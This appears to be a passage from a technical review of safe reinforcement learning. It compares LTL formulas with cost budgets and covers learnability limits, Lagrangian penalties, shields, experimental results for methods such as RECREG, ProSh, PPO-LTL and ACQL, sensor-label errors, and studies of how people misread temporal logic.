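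A budget that must hold in every run, not just on average, also needs memory. With costs of 0 or 1, three budgets of 25 produce 26³ = 17,576 combinations of running totals, more than the three deadline rules produce.

A designer can more easily require too many memory states with a formula than by writing out a cost function directly. The rule about five-bit patient codes takes only a few lines, but it requires a cost function with four billion memory states, which nobody would write out by hand.

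### What a learning guarantee promises

Even with a small automaton, the agent has to learn how the environment behaves. The usual standard for a guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must produce a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is within ε of the best achievable value, which for a formula is the highest achievable probability of satisfying it. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, there is at most a 10% chance that the policy's satisfaction probability is more than five percentage points below the best achievable.

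The guarantee has to hold in every environment of a given size. The number N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the agent does not know them. Yang and colleagues use an efficient version, in which N must grow at most polynomially in these quantities, but the polynomial's constants can depend on the formula. A huge automaton can make those constants very large, so a formula that is efficiently learnable in this sense may still need an impractical amount of data.

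Yang and colleagues prove that only finitary formulas, those that can always be decided true or false within a fixed number of steps, can have such a guarantee. This excludes R1 to R4.

### An event with probability one in a million

The proof uses two environments that the agent cannot tell apart. In both, the robot stands in a lobby with two jammed doors, east and west. The charger is behind the east door in the first environment and behind the west door in the second. The other door leads to a room that the robot can never leave. Each time the robot pushes a door, the door opens with probability p and the robot goes through. Otherwise nothing happens. The formula is F charger.

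The best policy is to keep pushing the right door, which leads to the charger with probability 1 however small p is. To find out which door is right, the robot has to see one of them open. In N tries, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, the probability is about 0.095. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the robot's experience is the same in both environments. A policy that always pushes the east door always reaches the charger in one environment and never in the other. Choosing a door at random on every try reaches it with probability 0.5 in both, which is not close to optimal. In at least one of the two environments, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy is therefore at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55 per cent.

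Yang and colleagues show that a guarantee with failure probability δ needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 and p of one in a million, this is about 1.6 million. If p is one in a billion, it is 1.6 billion. The user has to choose N without knowing p, so no choice is large enough for every environment. Better exploration would not help, because the result holds even for an algorithm that can sample any action in any state whenever it likes.

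The same pair works for other formulas after a change of labels. If a formula is not finitary, some endless loop either satisfies it but could still lead to a violation at any time, or violates it but could still lead to satisfaction at any time. Yang and colleagues put the labels of this loop on the lobby, so the result again depends on which door opens. For R1, the loop consists of staying out of the stairwell, which is behind one of the doors.

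Alur and colleagues prove a similar result for safety rules alone. In a hospital version of their argument, the robot can stay in a lobby forever or move to a storeroom and stay there. In one environment, the lobby is safe and every step in the storeroom carries a tiny risk of an accident, while in the other the two rooms are swapped. Over an endless run, any constant risk leads to an accident with probability 1, so no policy is nearly optimal in both environments.

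Suppose an algorithm produced at most N bad policies, with probability at least 0.9, in every environment of this size. Alur and colleagues choose a risk small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, no accident occurs in the algorithm's first 2N + 1 steps. Without an accident, its experience is the same as in a third environment that has no risk. In that third environment, with probability at least 0.8, most of its first 2N + 1 policies must suit a safe lobby. Also with probability at least 0.8, most must suit a safe storeroom. These two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6, and no such algorithm can exist.

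Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on two pairs of formulas and environments, one of which was the two-door problem. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples an algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90 per cent of attempts rose steeply. The algorithms eventually learned, but a user who did not know p could not have known when to stop.

The theorem describes worst cases, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that learning from LTL often works well in practice. Rare events are still a problem, however. If a robot makes 100,000 moves without an accident, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk per move is below about 3 in 100,000. A risk at that level would cause an accident in about 3 per cent of 1,000-move shifts.

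### Ways to recover a guarantee

The theorem assumes an endless run in an environment about which the agent has no prior knowledge. Dropping either assumption can restore a guarantee.

A specification with a fixed horizon, such as "Stay out of the stairwell for the 1,000 steps of this shift", is finitary and therefore learnable. Yang and colleagues prove this by turning the formula into a total reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. In the two-door example, either door has only about a 0.001 probability of opening within 1,000 steps, so every policy is within 0.001 of the best and the robot no longer needs to know which door is right.

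The horizon therefore determines which events matter. A robot working three shifts a day takes about 1.1 million steps a year. Over that horizon, it reaches the charger with probability 0.67 if it pushes the right door and never reaches it if it pushes the wrong one. A guarantee is still possible but requires much more data. LTL is also clumsy for fixed horizons, since "for 100 steps" becomes a list of 100 conditions. Yang and colleagues point to other specification languages that express such rules briefly.

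Suppose an engineer can promise that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. A door that can open would then have about a 1 per cent chance of staying shut through 4,600 tries, so after that many failures the robot can safely treat it as locked. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a guarantee based on such a minimum. In a game or a simulator, the designer can often read the minimum from the code. Any figure is hard to justify for wheels that slip or people who step out of doorways. The minimum also depends on the length of a step. If the robot chooses actions twice as often, the probability of a given mishap per step roughly halves.

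**Knowledge of the environment's structure or speed.** The guarantee of Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm depends on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. If the engineer knows that this takes at most 10,000 steps, they can rule out a door that needs a million tries on average. Alur and colleagues describe the same algorithm as assuming that the agent knows which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are. In the two-door example, the agent could use this knowledge to identify the right door without trying either.

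In 2019 Ashok and colleagues introduced an algorithm for formulas such as F charger that runs for a set time and then returns a policy and its error bound ε. The user learns how good the policy is guaranteed to be after the run, instead of choosing the accuracy beforehand. In difficult environments ε can be 1, in which case the user knows that the policy has no guarantee.

Littman and colleagues designed GLTL, a discounted variant of LTL in which each temporal operator expires after a random time. "Always stay out of the stairwell" becomes "stay out until the operator expires". An operator that expires with probability 0.001 at each step lasts 1,000 steps on average. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that GLTL objectives are PAC-learnable. They proved the same for discounted reward machines and, when the discount factors are fixed, for one of the methods that approach LTL as those factors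 approach 1.

GLTL keeps the operators of LTL but changes their meaning. A robot that enters the stairwell at step 3,000 of every run always violates R1, but with the expiry rate above, it satisfies the GLTL version with probability 0.95, because the operator has usually expired by then. A designer can choose a slower expiry to catch later violations, but this requires more data.

### Why discounted cost is easier to learn

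PAC algorithms for discounted totals have existed for decades, an apparent advantage of cost budgets over formulas. They are possible because distant events hardly affect a discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for the first violation only, an algorithm that must be accurate to within 0.01 can ignore everything from step 459 on.

In the two-door example, let the robot incur a cost of 1 when it enters the room it cannot leave. With p at one in a million, always pushing the wrong door has an expected discounted cost of about 0.0001, and always pushing the right door has a cost of 0. A learner that guarantees accuracy to within 0.01 may return either policy, and both meet a budget of 0.01. The guarantee is correct, but it does not establish whether the robot ever gets trapped, which is the condition the formula expresses. A robot that always pushes the wrong door eventually gets trapped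 with probability 1.

Raising γ to 0.999999 increases the loss from choosing the wrong door to about 0.5, so the learner now has to tell the doors apart. But it also increases the number of steps that count from hundreds to millions, and the amount of data needed grows with that number.

Budgets lose their PAC guarantee if they cover an endless run without discounting. Alur and colleagues note that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average rewards either, because such rewards can encode safety rules. But a formula about a single shift is as learnable as an undiscounted budget for that shift. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how much the distant future counts, which a designer has to decide for both budgets and formulas.

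## Training penalties, shields and the experimental record

Once a designer writes a budget or a formula, an algorithm has to find a policy that satisfies it. Most of the experiments use either a rising penalty, known as Lagrangian training, or a shield.

### Adjusting the price of a violation

The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the constraint in a single number:

L = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d).

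The *multiplier* λ is the penalty for each unit of cost and is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program estimates the expected cost, Ĉ.
2. The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. The program replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)), where α is a step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If λ reaches zero, cost no longer affects what the agent learns. PPO-LTL, the method in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applies this update with a separate multiplier for each rule.

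Suppose the hospital limits floor wear to 25 units per shift. On quick routes the robot makes 40 deliveries and causes 30 units of wear, while on slow routes it makes 30 deliveries and causes 20. The quick routes score 40 − 30λ and the slow ones 30 − 20λ, so the quick routes score higher when λ is below 1. With α = 0.06 and a learner that finds the better choice in every round, training proceeds as follows.

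| Round | λ | Routes | Wear | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Quick | 30 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Quick | 30 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Quick | 30 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Quick | 30 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Slow | 20 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Quick | 30 | 1.2 |

The robot exceeds its wear limit in the first four rounds because λ rises only in response to excess wear. After that, its wear alternates between above and below the limit. A smaller α makes these later swings smaller but prolongs the initial violation. At α = 0.006, the robot would exceed the limit for 34 rounds.

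The best policy uses quick routes for half the shifts, but the penalty does not favor that mixture over other policies. At λ = 1, quick routes, slow routes and every mixture of the two score 10.

Real learners change their policies gradually, which smooths the swings, but they also work with noisy estimates of cost. Suppose the limit is one stairwell entry per 100 shifts and the robot's true rate is two. About two times in three, a batch of 20 shifts contains no entries, and λ falls even though the policy is breaking its limit.

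Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who developed the shield ProSh, write that Lagrangian methods give good trade-offs after enough training and tuning but cannot guarantee safety at any point. The convergence theorem for PPO-LTL bounds how far the policy and the multiplier are, on average, from a point where small changes no longer help. But the bound for the multiplier includes a term proportional to the largest possible gap between cost and limit, and more training does not shrink that term, so the theorem does not establish that the final policy meets its limit.

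### Leaving the weight fixed

Some methods keep the weight constant and leave its choice to the designer. Shah and colleagues add λ times a formula-based score to the ordinary reward. They prove that the best policy also maximises the formula's score if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and ε is a lower bound on the gap in score between the policies that do best on the formula and all the others. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, λ has to exceed 10,000. Nobody usually knows the gap, so in practice Shah and colleagues tried several values.

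Agents had to tour three coloured regions while avoiding a fourth. With λ at 100 or 200, they never completed a tour and collected ordinary rewards of 63 and 70, respectively. With λ at 300, they averaged two completed tours and an ordinary reward of 37. Raising λ to 400 made little difference. The useful range began somewhere between 200 and 300, and could be found only by trial and error.

Quint and colleagues penalised a simulated running robot for breaking their rule against dithering. As they increased the penalty from zero, violations per episode fell from 81 to 17. Reward first rose from 1,459 to 2,524, presumably because dithering also slows the robot, but dropped to 639 at the largest penalty.

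### How a shield decides what to block

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the classical shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018. Building one requires a safety formula and a *safety abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only the behaviour needed to judge whether an action is safe.

A program combines the abstraction with the automaton for the formula, as in a product MDP. It then treats the result as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks any next state that the abstraction allows. The program works backwards from the *violated* states and marks a state as lost if every action there could lead to a violated or lost state. It repeats this until it finds no more lost states. When the robot is running, the shield replaces any action that could lead to a violated or lost state.

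Suppose a ramp slopes down to the stairwell, and the robot's wheels might slip there whatever it does. The ramp is then unsafe, even though no rule forbids it. The corridor above is safe because the robot can turn back there, but the shield blocks the move onto the ramp. For R2, the shield blocks the ward door while the automaton is in *waiting* and allows the robot through once the automaton is in *disinfected*.

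If the abstraction includes every possible transition, a shielded agent that starts in a safe state never violates the formula, from the first training step onward and however bad its own policy is. Shielding suits R1, R2 and R3, whose violations happen at a definite step. It cannot enforce R4 in the same way, because no single action breaks that rule.

The game ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million slip counts the same as a certain one. If the ramp is the only way to the pharmacy, the robot will never deliver there. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the lowest achievable probability of violation from each state s:

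v(s) = 1 if s is a violation, and otherwise v(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

If each ramp crossing has a 0.001 probability of ending in the stairwell, a shield with a limit of 0.01 per shift could allow ten crossings. This requires tracking how much of the limit remains and knowing the probability of slipping.

### Shields without a known model

That last requirement is hard to meet, since the lack of an accurate model is usually why an agent has to learn. Three shields from 2025 and 2026 replace some of the missing knowledge with data. RECREG has one mode for known probabilities and two for unknown ones.

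| Shield | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Every transition that matters for safety | No violations |
| Probabilistic | The probabilities of those transitions | Violation probability within a chosen limit |
| Robust | Enough recorded transitions to bound the probabilities | The same limit, with high confidence |
| RECREG, model-based | Many visits to every state and action, and a horizon within which danger shows | The same limit, with high confidence |
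| RECREG, model-free | The same horizon, and a learned estimate of risk | The same limit once the estimate has converged |
| ProSh | A learned estimate of future cost | Expected cost within the budget plus a multiple of the estimate's error |

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from recorded transitions from earlier runs or a simulator. For each unknown probability, they calculate a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then uses the worst value in each range.

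Suppose the robot has crossed the ramp 1,000 times and slipped into the stairwell twice. The estimated risk is 0.002, but with 95 per cent confidence the true risk could be as high as about 0.006. If the limit is 0.005, a shield that uses the estimate allows another crossing, while a robust shield, which uses the upper bound, blocks it. After 10,000 crossings with 20 slips, the upper bound falls to about 0.003 and the robust shield also allows a crossing.

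The agent's state also includes a *violation budget*, which is how much probability of breaking the formula it is still allowed. The shield permits any random choice of actions for which the expected budget at the next step, under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the current budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this allows exactly the policies that are safe for every probability in the ranges estimated from the data.

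In the reported experiments, the proposed shields kept agents safe in unknown environments and allowed higher rewards as the number of samples grew. Shields based on single estimates sometimes let agents exceed the permitted risk. If no simulator reproduces the ramp accurately, collecting the data requires letting the robot slip on the real one.

### RECREG and its backup policy

RECREG trains two policies at once. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy minimises the probability of violating the formula. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then follows the backup policy. The shield allows the action if this probability is below that step's threshold, εₜ, and otherwise lets the backup policy choose. The thresholds add up to at most ε, the total permitted risk.

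Goodall and Belardinelli prove a theorem that the overall probability of violation is at most ε. As stated, the bound appears to leave out risk from the backup policy. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the robot starts in a state where even the backup policy's first move has a 0.0099 probability of causing a violation. If no violation occurs, the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.0049, and the shield allows it because the threshold is 0.005. The total risk is about 0.015. A bound of 2ε would cover this case.

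The guarantee for the model-based mode also requires an enormous amount of data. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent and ε′ is smaller than the threshold for a single step. If ε = 0.01 is divided equally over a shift of 1,000 steps, the threshold for each step is 0.00001. With H = 20 and 1,000 states, the formula then gives more than 10¹⁵ visits to each pair, ignoring constant factors.

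RECREG does much better in experiments than this bound suggests. Goodall and Belardinelli report that it reached the required safety probability in almost all cases on a set of small simulated environments, with ten training runs each. The exceptions were mostly in the larger of these environments. Seven other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, were less consistently safe, and they often earned less reward when they did meet the safety requirement.

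Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier probabilistic shield, when both had the exact transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
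| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each shield fell short of the requirement by about one standard deviation in one environment. RECREG earned more in all four environments, although ProbShield can in theory reach the best return that the overall limit allows. ProbShield's agent has to divide its remaining risk among all possible next states. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute its lower return to this action space, which may make the best policy hard to learn.

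The video game experiments combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict what the game will do next. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, one rule resembles R3: after picking up a diver, the agent must surface within 30 steps. RECREG earned more reward than a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 and another shield, with a low violation rate. A second rule mostly describes good play, and DreamerV3 without any constraint also rarely violated it, so this rule does little to show which safety method is better.

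### Shielding a cost budget

ProSh uses a shield to enforce a cost budget. The agent's state includes its remaining budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur. A neural network called the *critic* estimates the lowest possible future cost after each action. If the agent's choices would exceed the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

Suppose the robot has a remaining budget of 0.3, costs are not discounted, and it proposes a route with an expected cost that the critic estimates at 0.8. The safest alternative has an expected cost of 0.2. The shield selects the proposed route with probability 1/6 and the alternative with probability 5/6, which gives an expected cost of 0.3. ProSh thus permits the randomized policies that a classical shield excludes.

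Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the excess could be 20, which is twice the cost limit in four of their six tasks. To keep it below 1, the error has to be below 0.005. Such accuracy is least likely early in training, before the critic has seen much data. They suggest a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy as a topic for later work.

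The experiments compared ProSh with five other methods on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per task. ProSh's cost stayed below the limit throughout on the two running tasks, and after a short initial period on the two circling tasks. ProSh was less successful on the two tasks where a robot drives to goals among hazards. On one, its cost sometimes exceeded the limit, and on the other, the limit fell within the variation between runs.

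PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations, was the most reliably safe of the five alternatives. It earned very little reward on the two goal tasks but more than ProSh on one of the running tasks. The two Lagrangian methods mostly exceeded their limits, although one matched ProSh on the other running task.

### Removing the shield after training

A shield can stop violations without teaching the agent to avoid them. Quint and colleagues tested this in three Atari games with a simple shield that advances the automaton one step and rejects any action that would violate the rule. One rule forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row, so the agent always had a permitted action.

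Agents never violated this rule with the shield on. The table gives violations per 100 steps for agents that had the shield only during training and for agents that never had one.

| Game | Shield only during training | Never shielded |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.09 | 13.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| *Space Invaders* | 14.6 | 10.9 |

In *Breakout*, the agent kept the habit of following the rule, but in *Space Invaders* it broke the rule more often than an agent that had never had a shield. Quint and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest reward, so the results do not show how well an agent could learn the rule if the settings were chosen for that purpose.

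Goodall and Belardinelli describe one reason agents fail to learn from shields. If the learner treats a rejected action as if it had been executed, the agent gets credit for what the shield's replacement action achieved and keeps proposing dangerous actions. RECREG avoids this by giving every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative.

### Adding automaton state to PPO-Lagrangian

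Quint and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on 12 Safety Gym tasks, with and without automaton state in the agent's observations. Both versions used the same collision cost and limit of 25. At the end of training, the version with automaton state had fewer violations in nine tasks, a higher return in seven, and both in four.

In one box-pushing task, the violation rate fell from 39 to 3 per cent of an unconstrained agent's, while the return fell from 88 to 74 per cent. In one button-pressing task, violations rose from 1 to 15 per cent. The clearest benefit was a lower total cost accumulated during training in 11 tasks.

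Both versions had the same cost, so the experiment does not test whether a temporal rule works better than a collision cost. It measures the benefit of the extra input, the automaton state. This input may have helped by summarising the present rather than by providing memory of the past, because the automaton for this rule reads only the current hazard level, which the agent can already work out from its sensors. A third version that received the hazard level but no automaton state would have separated these explanations.

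### PPO-LTL against plain PPO

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) compares PPO-LTL with several other methods, with three training runs per method. In ZonesEnv, a robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". PPO-LTL-A has a stricter cost limit than PPO-LTL-B. PPO-Mask replaces actions that look immediately dangerous with fixed responses such as braking.

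| Method | Reward | Wall-hit rate, % | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1 | – |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 ± 2.82 | 6.0 ± 2.0 | – |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5 | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1 | 0.0018 |

Plain PPO, which had no safety constraint, hit walls least often and earned about as much reward as PPO-LTL. Their wall-hit rates differed by less than the variation between training runs, so the experiment does not show that either method is better at avoiding walls.

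Wall hits are also a poor measure of whether an agent visits zones in the required order. The paper reports a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian and calls its high reward deceptive because of it, but does not report this cost for PPO-LTL or plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier ended at zero, so its penalty had no effect by then. This suggests that the agent was training under a different rule, because a cost of 56.98 should have raised the multiplier if it had counted towards the constraint.

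The PPO-LTL multipliers are also tiny. With a multiplier of 0.0048, even a cost of 56.98 would subtract only 0.27 from a reward of about 18. A shield with an accurate model and a rule about walls would have prevented most wall hits, so the high hit rate for shielding is not evidence against shields in general.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the LTL rules covered collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings, among other things. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two other safe-learning methods.

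| Method | Collision rate | Collisions | Episode length | Share of route completed | Distance | Speed | Cost | Final λ | Deviation from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 8.0 | 4,030 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 6.58 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.77 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 7.3 | 9,460 | 0.083 ± 0.111 | 6.37 | 0.07 | – | – | 0.87 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 57.3 | 926 | 0.027 ± 0.011 | 6.92 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.12 |
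| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 38.0 | 1,338 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 2.38 | 1.06 | – | – | 0.37 |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 164.3 | 93 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 18.87 | 10.63 | – | – | 0.52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 103.0 | 6,616 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 7.78 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 154.3 | 703 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 5.96 | 3.57 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 10.0 | 4,859 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 12.79 | 1.48 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

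PPO-LTL-A had the lowest collision rate, 45 per cent below plain PPO's, but the difference could easily be due to chance because there were only three runs and the results varied so much. The collision counts rank the two methods the other way, with an average of 154 for PPO-LTL-A and 8 for plain PPO, and dividing the counts by episode length does not reproduce the collision rates. PPO-LTL-A's cost was more than twelve times its limit of 0.02.

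PPO-LTL-B's lead in route completion is more convincing, since its runs varied little and it completed 18 times as much of the route as plain PPO. But additional tests cast doubt on whether the temporal rules were responsible. A version that penalised only collisions, with a loose limit, completed 0.269 of the route on average and had a collision rate of 0.193. Its three runs differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 0.297, and three other collision-only versions completed less. When the experimenters removed only the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, between those of PPO-LTL-A and PPO-LTL-B.

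These agents trained for just 100,000 steps, and even the best completed only about a quarter of the route, so the ranking might change with more training.

### Changing how costs combine over time

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents ACQL, a method that derives two conditions from each automaton state: what the agent must reach next and what it must avoid until then. ACQL uses the robustness of the avoidance condition to estimate the worst future safety margin after each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated margin is positive.

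One test kept the learner and the automaton but replaced the worst margin with a discounted sum of costs. Across the tasks with safety rules, the success rate fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits. The paper argues that predicting whether a run will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting a long sum of future costs.

The test also changed how early the agent was warned. In the version with a sum, a cost appeared only when the agent broke the rule, whereas the margin shrinks as the agent approaches a forbidden region. This earlier warning may explain part of the improvement. Testing a sum of graded costs, such as a cost that rises within two metres of an obstacle, would show how much. Both versions used the automaton, so the result favours constraining the worst moment over constraining the total, but does not show that formulas are better than costs in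 general.

Manganaris and colleagues also compared ACQL with two existing methods for LTL tasks. One ended an episode at the first violation, and the other subtracted 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. They trained each method on three simulated robots, with five runs per task. When a four-legged robot had to reach a goal and avoid one region, ACQL succeeded in 85 per cent of test episodes, while the others succeeded in 4 and 9 per cent. When the region was forbidden only until the robot reached its first goal, ACQL succeeded in 88 per cent and the others never succeeded.

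Much of ACQL's lead comes from how it learns from failed attempts, which has little to do with safety. It treats the place the robot reached as if that had been the goal. Without this technique, its average success rate across all tasks except the endlessly repeating ones fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

Manganaris and colleagues did not compare ACQL with standard safe reinforcement learning methods because these would need significant changes to handle LTL tasks. Quint and colleagues had already made one such change with PPO-Lagrangian, adding automaton state to the observations and a cost to violations. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an ordinary cost budget on the same product MDP would have done as well as ACQL.

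The evidence for CyclER, which rewards partial progress through an automaton, has the same gap. Shah and colleagues tested their method on three tasks that required agents to visit several places repeatedly.

| Task | Completed rounds, CyclER | Completed rounds, no partial credit | Ordinary reward, CyclER | Ordinary reward, no partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions on a plane | 2.0 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 103.4 |
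| Four zones | 1.8 | 0.0 | −27.8 | −3.8 |
| Two buttons | 2.6 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 118.8 |

Agents without partial credit ignored the formula and collected more ordinary reward. Removing the ordinary reward helped them a little, but they still completed just 0.8 rounds on the plane and 0.6 with the buttons, so the ordinary reward was only part of the problem. Shah and colleagues also tried two methods with robustness-based rewards on two tasks, and agents trained with them completed no rounds. The experiments show that partial credit helps agents learn long tasks, but none of the agents had a cost budget.

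### What a fair test would hold equal

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a formula or an ordinary cost works better for R3, the 20-step charging deadline. The formula version charges 1 for a missed deadline, and the ordinary version charges for every step away from the charger with a low battery. A comparison of these two alone would be misleading if only the formula version let the robot see the countdown. Four versions separate the effects:

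| | Robot sees the countdown | Robot does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for a missed deadline | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Cost for each step away | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Versions 1 and 3 have the same memory, so the difference between them comes from the cost. The difference between versions 1 and 2 comes from the countdown. All four versions need the same sensors, learning algorithm, amount of training and number of tuning attempts. A shielded version would need a further control, because a shield with a map has information the other versions lack. The fairest control is to give every version the map.

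Every version of the robot also has to be judged by the same measure. If the hospital cares about missed deadlines, the experimenters should count them for every version, including those trained on a different cost. They should report the count both during and after training, because a shield may prevent violations early in training, while a penalty may reduce them only later. It would also help to report how late the robot was and how many deliveries it made, so that a robot that stays parked does not rank best.

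Three training runs are too few to detect small differences. In ZonesEnv, the wall-hit rates of plain PPO and PPO-LTL-B differ by one percentage point, and the standard deviations across runs are 2.1 and 3.1 points. An experiment would need about 110 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A PPO-LTL run in ZonesEnv took just under four minutes, so 110 of them would take about seven hours.

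## Where labels, formulas, weights and limits come from

A constrained learner depends on inputs that people supply. Wachi and colleagues take the cost function, its discount factor and its limit as given, and temporal-logic methods take the labels, the formula and the required probability as given. A proof that a policy satisfies a constraint can therefore establish that the policy is safe only if the constraint and the labels are right.

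### Detectors that miss the stairwell

A simulator stores the stairwell's position, but a real robot has to detect the stairwell, perhaps with a camera and an image classifier. Suppose the classifier misses the stairwell in 1 per cent of frames. The monitor for G ¬stairwell uses the classifier's output, so if the robot rolls over the top step during one of those frames, it can fall downstairs in a run that satisfies the formula. A cost of 1 per time step in the stairwell and a shield both have the same weakness because they rely on the same output.

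The classifier's misses tend to cluster, since the same glare or broken lamp affects every frame. It will therefore miss three stairwell frames in a row more often than the one time in a million expected if misses were independent. Learning can make this worse. If the classifier never recognises one badly lit staircase, the agent incurs no cost for entering it and will learn to use it if that saves time.

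False alarms affect cost budgets and temporal-logic formulas differently. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports the stairwell in 0.1 per cent of frames. Over a shift of 1,000 steps, false alarms add about one step to the unsafe count, which a designer can allow for in the budget. But a robot that never goes near the stairs will appear to violate G ¬stairwell in 63 per cent of shifts.

An automaton can also make an error persist. Under R2, a single false report of "disinfect" moves the automaton to *disinfected* for the rest of the shift, and any cost based on the automaton's state carries the same error.

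### A traffic rule that allows running a red light

Even with perfect labels, a formula can express the wrong rule. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives this example of a driving rule:

G(intersection → F green).

A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula as soon as the light changes. If the light turns green infinitely often, the formula holds whatever the car does.

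The obvious correction, G(intersection → green), is too strict, because a car that enters on green may still be crossing when the light changes. The rule should apply to the moment of entry:

G((¬intersection ∧ X intersection) → X green).

If the car is outside the intersection at one step and inside it at the next, the light must be green at that second step. The label "green" must refer to the light for the car's lane. A designer who wants to let the car enter on amber when it cannot stop safely needs more labels.

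The error probably did not affect the results, because the faulty formula is only an illustration and the paper's driving experiments do not measure red-light violations. A simple check for bad prefixes, which are finite sequences of events that prove a violation, would have exposed the error. A camera can record a car running a red light, so the traffic rule is a safety rule and its formula needs bad prefixes, but the faulty formula has none.

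### How often people get formulas wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand LTL. The study was prompted by a research talk where two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience noticed. Students and researchers translated short English statements into LTL and short formulas into English. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) put similar questions to four further groups. Three of them answered questions mainly about finite runs. The fourth, an embedded-systems class, answered one set of questions before a lecture on LTL and another after it.

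| Study | Group | Respondents | Wrong formulas, % | Wrong descriptions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 47 | 23 |
| First | Researchers | 29 | 28 | 15 |
| First | Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 47 | 24 |
| Second | Attendees of an expert symposium and colleagues | 24 | 34 | 20 |
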